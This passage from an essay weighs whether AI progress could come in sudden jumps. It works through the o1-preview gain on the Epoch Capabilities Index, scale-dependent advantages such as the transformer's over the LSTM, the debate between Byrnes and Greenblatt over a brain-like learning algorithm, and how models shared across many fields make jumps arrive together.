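Jumps also tend to come with a change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts found 15 trends in which that rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. This was a quick check, but it suggests that progress after a jump can matter as much as the jump itself.

Software improved more smoothly in the areas that Grace studied, such as chess, Go and physics simulation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Grace's estimate that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress in these areas as better hardware did. That record ends before AlphaGo, so it doesn't guarantee that a new general method would also arrive smoothly.

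### Reasoning models as a test case

The newest general method to spread through AI is reinforcement learning on written reasoning. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training rewards the chains that lead to correct answers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, calls this probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. The method reached the public in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview.

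The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 4.2 points between March 2023 and June 2024, then by another 5.9 points by September, when o1-preview came out. By AI Impacts' method:

- earlier pace = 4.2 ÷ 1.25 years ≈ 3.4 points a year
- gain at that pace = 5.9 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 1.75 years of progress
- jump = 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5 years

That is far below the ten-year threshold, and it is probably still too high, because the earlier pace looks unusually slow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how the ECI responds to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. They also cite estimates that training compute grows four- or fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these should have produced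 much faster progress:

- growth in effective compute = 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times a year
- expected pace = 6.5 × ln 13.5 ≈ 17 points a year

At 3.4 points a year, the record had been rising at a fifth of that rate. The months before o1-preview may have been a lull, in which case some of the jump was only a return to normal. The result depends heavily on which pace one uses:

| Earlier pace | Size of the o1-preview jump |
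|---|---|
| 3.4 points a year, as measured from March 2023 to June 2024 | 18 months |
| 8 points a year, as an intermediate assumption | 6 months |
| 14 points a year, the pace since September 2024 | 2 months |
| 17 points a year, as predicted from compute and algorithms | 1 month |

The change of pace was larger than the jump. Progress on the index sped up from 3.4 to 14 points a year, which fits AI Impacts' observation that jumps and changes of pace tend to occur together.

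The first reasoning model also seems to have achieved only part of the gain possible with the method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On Cunningham and colleagues' slope, that equals 15 points on the ECI. o1-preview gained 5.9 points, equivalent to about 2.5 times the compute. If both estimates are right, more than half of the gain came from later models. However, the estimates use different data, and OpenAI probably made other improvements in o1-preview too.

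### Gains that grow with scale

The transformer was a bigger change. It replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both types, with up to 29 million parameters, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

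The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, when the transformer appeared, and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

They then added the other main improvements up to 2023:

- LSTM to transformer: 352 times
- switching to the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data: 3.7 times
- everything else they counted: 2.6 times
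- total: roughly 3,400 times

On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has been less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. The gains from small refinements also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the components they tested, including the move from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement on small models, but using the components together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

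These figures involve a huge extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than the largest models of 2023. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than estimated.

If the finding holds, one old invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose developers adopt the transformer, never improve it, and train larger models each year. Their algorithm would seem to become more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with the previous year's transformer. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks this explains much of the smooth trend in estimates of algorithmic efficiency. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that new methods arrive gradually.

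Researchers also disagree about the normal rate of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold, and use threefold in their own calculation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 60-fold on one calculation and 16-fold on another. A new method that made training ten times as efficient would equal about two years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate, but less than seven months at the 60-fold rate.

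Gains that grow with scale can arrive gradually or all at once, depending on when people test the method. In a hypothetical example, a new method needs three times as much compute as the current one in a first small experiment, but its relative efficiency doubles each time the training run becomes ten times larger.

| Size of training run, compared with the first test | Efficiency of the new method, compared with the current one |
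|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 times |
| 100 | 1.3 times |
| 10,000 | 5.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 21 times |

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, training runs take about six and a half years to grow from the scale in the second row to the scale in the last. A laboratory that kept testing the method would see the method's advantage build up over those years. But if everyone gave up after the first test and somebody tried again at a million times the scale, the 21-fold gain, equivalent to 2.2 years of growth in compute, would arrive at once.

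Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods could make small models worse and large ones better. Forethought adds that such methods become harder to miss as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would obviously have beaten an LSTM, perhaps by a hundredfold instead of the thousandfold gain from a well-built one. So a late discovery could produce a larger jump, but a very late one is unlikely as long as people keep trying alternatives.

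Some recent innovations also work best at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 11 times as many, on more powerful chips. DeepSeek combined several improvements, and the most important ones were most effective in large training runs.

### Why weak versions usually come first

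Christiano's view that innovations start small has a practical basis. The first version of a new method usually has bad settings and obvious waste, and it competes with a method that thousands of people have tuned for years. It may be useful for only a few tasks, or as one part of an existing system. Performance then rises as people fix its problems one at a time.

Heavy investment strengthens this argument. When a small improvement can earn a company billions of dollars, its researchers have good reason to try a promising idea while it still works badly. They also have enough computing power to get some gains from an inefficient version. By the time the method works well, it should already have raised the record several times.

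Reasoning models fit this account reasonably well, since the first release seems to have brought less than half of the eventual gain. The transformer also gained value as people scaled it up. But the gap between a weak version and a strong one can be short. For the superconductors, it was only a year. In a field where new models come out every few months, a year is enough time for several intermediate releases but gives everyone else little time to prepare.

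### A learning algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes expects a much more abrupt change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never scale to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. He thinks a different and fairly simple learning algorithm could reach it, and that the human brain proves such an algorithm exists. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and people used that one design to learn to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

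His estimates of what the algorithm would need are extremely low:

- **Computing power.** Training would take less than a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that means 2 × 10²² or fewer. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough.
- **Research.** Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take up to about 30 person-years of work.
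- **Time.** That stage would last two years at most, and possibly no time at all, if a single training run passed both points.

Large existing stocks of computing hardware could make the jump bigger. Without waiting for new data centres, a company able to repeat GPT-4's training run could instead train a thousand systems of this kind, or try one that used a thousand times as much compute.

Byrnes also explains why people might not see a useful weak version of a new method first. Language models were useful early because they imitated human writing, but a brain-like learner would have to work its way up from almost nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did. It would attract little money or attention until it could do something that language models can't. General models raise the standard that a new method has to beat every year. A method could therefore improve steadily for years without breaking any record,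 as aircraft did before they could cross the Atlantic.

One objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of profit potential. But he points out that nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and that some mathematical proofs look simple only after someone has found them. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the brain learns, so unlike computer Go before AlphaGo, the field already has plenty of people. If Byrnes is right, the algorithm remains undiscovered because the problem is hard.

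The most detailed reply, apparently by Ryan Greenblatt, accepts that a very different method might exist but doubts that it would arrive suddenly. Language models also have a simple core that could be explained in about 30 pages, yet turning it into current systems took years of research. Developers could make an early brain-like method useful sooner by combining it with a language model or training it on human writing. Go programs took years to get from amateur to superhuman strength. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero's method would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled player to well above the best human. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, that would take between two and four years.

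He also thinks that large computing stocks would make the method's arrival more gradual. Suppose a new method initially needs 2 × 10²⁸ operations to match a human expert, and researchers make it ten times as efficient every year:

- a laboratory that can afford 2 × 10²⁶ operations gets there after two years
- someone limited to 2 × 10²² operations gets there after six years

In this example, large laboratories have working systems four years before anyone can train one on a gaming card. Byrnes's scenario requires the inefficient version either to fail at any scale or to go untested on large computers. Existing hardware makes a jump bigger if the efficient version comes first, but if an inefficient version comes first, the hardware lets people use it earlier.

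Byrnes replies that something specific would have to slow progress between the first impressive results and superintelligence, and he can't see what. Greenblatt thinks the need to improve efficiency would slow it. The first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap could take years.

In his later article, Byrnes looks for evidence in the history of language models. Apart from the transformer and better settings for it, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. His example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about 1/600 of the training cost. His rough breakdown is:

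6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes concludes that people get close to the limit of a method quickly, so a new method wouldn't need years of refinement. But a fivefold gain in seven years could also mean that improvements exist but are hard to find. He says that he has no experience training language models and that this kind of analogy is weak evidence.

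The brain is good evidence that a more efficient learner is possible, but weak evidence about how people would discover one. Byrnes's prediction of a very short final stage depends mostly on his own view of how brains work, which he doesn't defend in detail. His strongest point is about the threshold at which a new method becomes useful. If early versions can't be combined with language models and don't beat them at anything, records will give no warning of the jump.

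### Putting a probability on it

In another comment on Byrnes's article, Greenblatt (assuming he wrote it) estimates a roughly 10% chance of a sudden algorithmic advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and a roughly 20% chance of one before AI becomes far superhuman. He gives only about 3% to something like Byrnes's full scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He says he hasn't thought these estimates through carefully, but he also thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate large jumps.

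The first two figures imply that if no jump happens before AI research is automated, the chance of one afterwards is 11% (10 ÷ 90). The period after automation could be much shorter, so the risk per year might be much higher. Automated research could speed up the search for new methods. However, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra ECI point has recently raised research productivity by at most 9%, and self-sustaining acceleration would need 15%.

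The size of "two years of progress", like the o1-preview calculation, depends on the baseline. Greenblatt equates it with about 400 times as much effective compute, which is 39 ECI points on Cunningham and colleagues' slope. Two years at the recent pace is 28 points. By these measures, o1-preview's gain of 5.9 points was 15 to 21% of a two-year jump. At the slower pace before its release, it was a year and a half ahead of trend, or three-quarters of a two-year jump. A test of the 10% forecast therefore needs an index and a baseline fixed in advance.

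These are one person's judgments, but they are more useful than the count from AI Impacts, which covers mostly physical technologies and jumps of ten years or more. A ten-year jump at the current pace would add 140 points to the ECI, and nobody has explained what such a score would mean. A two-year jump is a more realistic concern.

### Neglected methods

As general models attract more people to work on them, a better method could stay neglected. A researcher working on a different method also has to outperform general models that keep improving, with a much smaller budget.

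The size of this effect is uncertain. Several teams have built alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV. One reader of Byrnes's article points out that these alternatives roughly match the transformer without clearly beating it, and takes this as a sign that most gains now come from scale. Another replies that the designs may all share a deeper limitation. Both readers could be right, because the alternatives change the network's structure but keep much of the way it learns.

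Laboratories could also change direction if larger training runs stopped producing better models. They would have thousands of skilled people and enormous computing clusters available for other ideas, and little reason to keep paying for a method that had stopped working. They are therefore likely to neglect the alternatives only while current methods keep improving, which is also when a new method is needed least.

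But this reply partly supports the case for a jump. Suppose five people have worked on a method for years, and then a large laboratory gives it 500 researchers and a thousand times the computing power. The same thing happened to computer Go, except that Go was a neglected game rather than a neglected method. The neglect explanation predicts that the method will improve very quickly.

Much of that improvement might not affect the frontier. If the method had scored 120 on the ECI while the best model scored 167, a sudden rise to 170 would raise the method's score by 50 points but the record by only three. The frontier would make a large jump only if the method overtook existing models by a wide margin before the laboratory's effort ran into diminishing returns. That is more likely if the method's advantage grows with scale, because an advantage that was not visible in small experiments would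 then appear in the first large training run.

A small group could also find the new method before returns from scaling slow, while large laboratories are still doing well with transformers. In that case, the laboratories' ability to change direction would mainly affect how fast they copied it.

### One release, many fields

Because so many fields now use the same few models, one release can carry a new ability into many of them at once.

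This changes the pattern of jumps, even if their average number stays the same. Imagine 20 fields, each with a 10% chance of a jump in any year:

| | Separate methods in each field | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of fields that jump per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year with no jumps | 12% | 90% |
| Chance that all 20 jump in the same year | Practically zero | 10% |

When fields use separate methods, a typical year has a jump or two somewhere, and people can get used to them. If all the fields share one method, they go most years without a jump and then all jump together. Real fields are somewhere in between, because they share models but have their own data and tools.

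A new general method would help some fields more than others. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning should help mathematics and coding more than management or design. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI that improves AI to bring rapid progress in software, games and mathematics, and slower progress in messier work. A method that learned from very few examples might instead help the messier fields more.

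Byrnes's algorithm would be the broadest. He compares it to a person who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot and gets much better at operating it within hours, without anyone running a research project first. A system that could learn like that wouldn't need new training data or post-training tasks for each job. It could close the method gap and many data gaps, including those in robotics, although people would still have to build the robots and give it access to them.

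Shared methods also make it harder to tell from a period without jumps whether the risk has fallen. If each of the 20 fields had an independent 10% chance of a jump each year, a decade without any would be almost impossible, and anyone who saw one could safely conclude that the risk had fallen. If all 20 fields depend on one shared method with the same 10% chance each year, a decade without jumps has a 35% chance of happening even though the risk hasn't changed.
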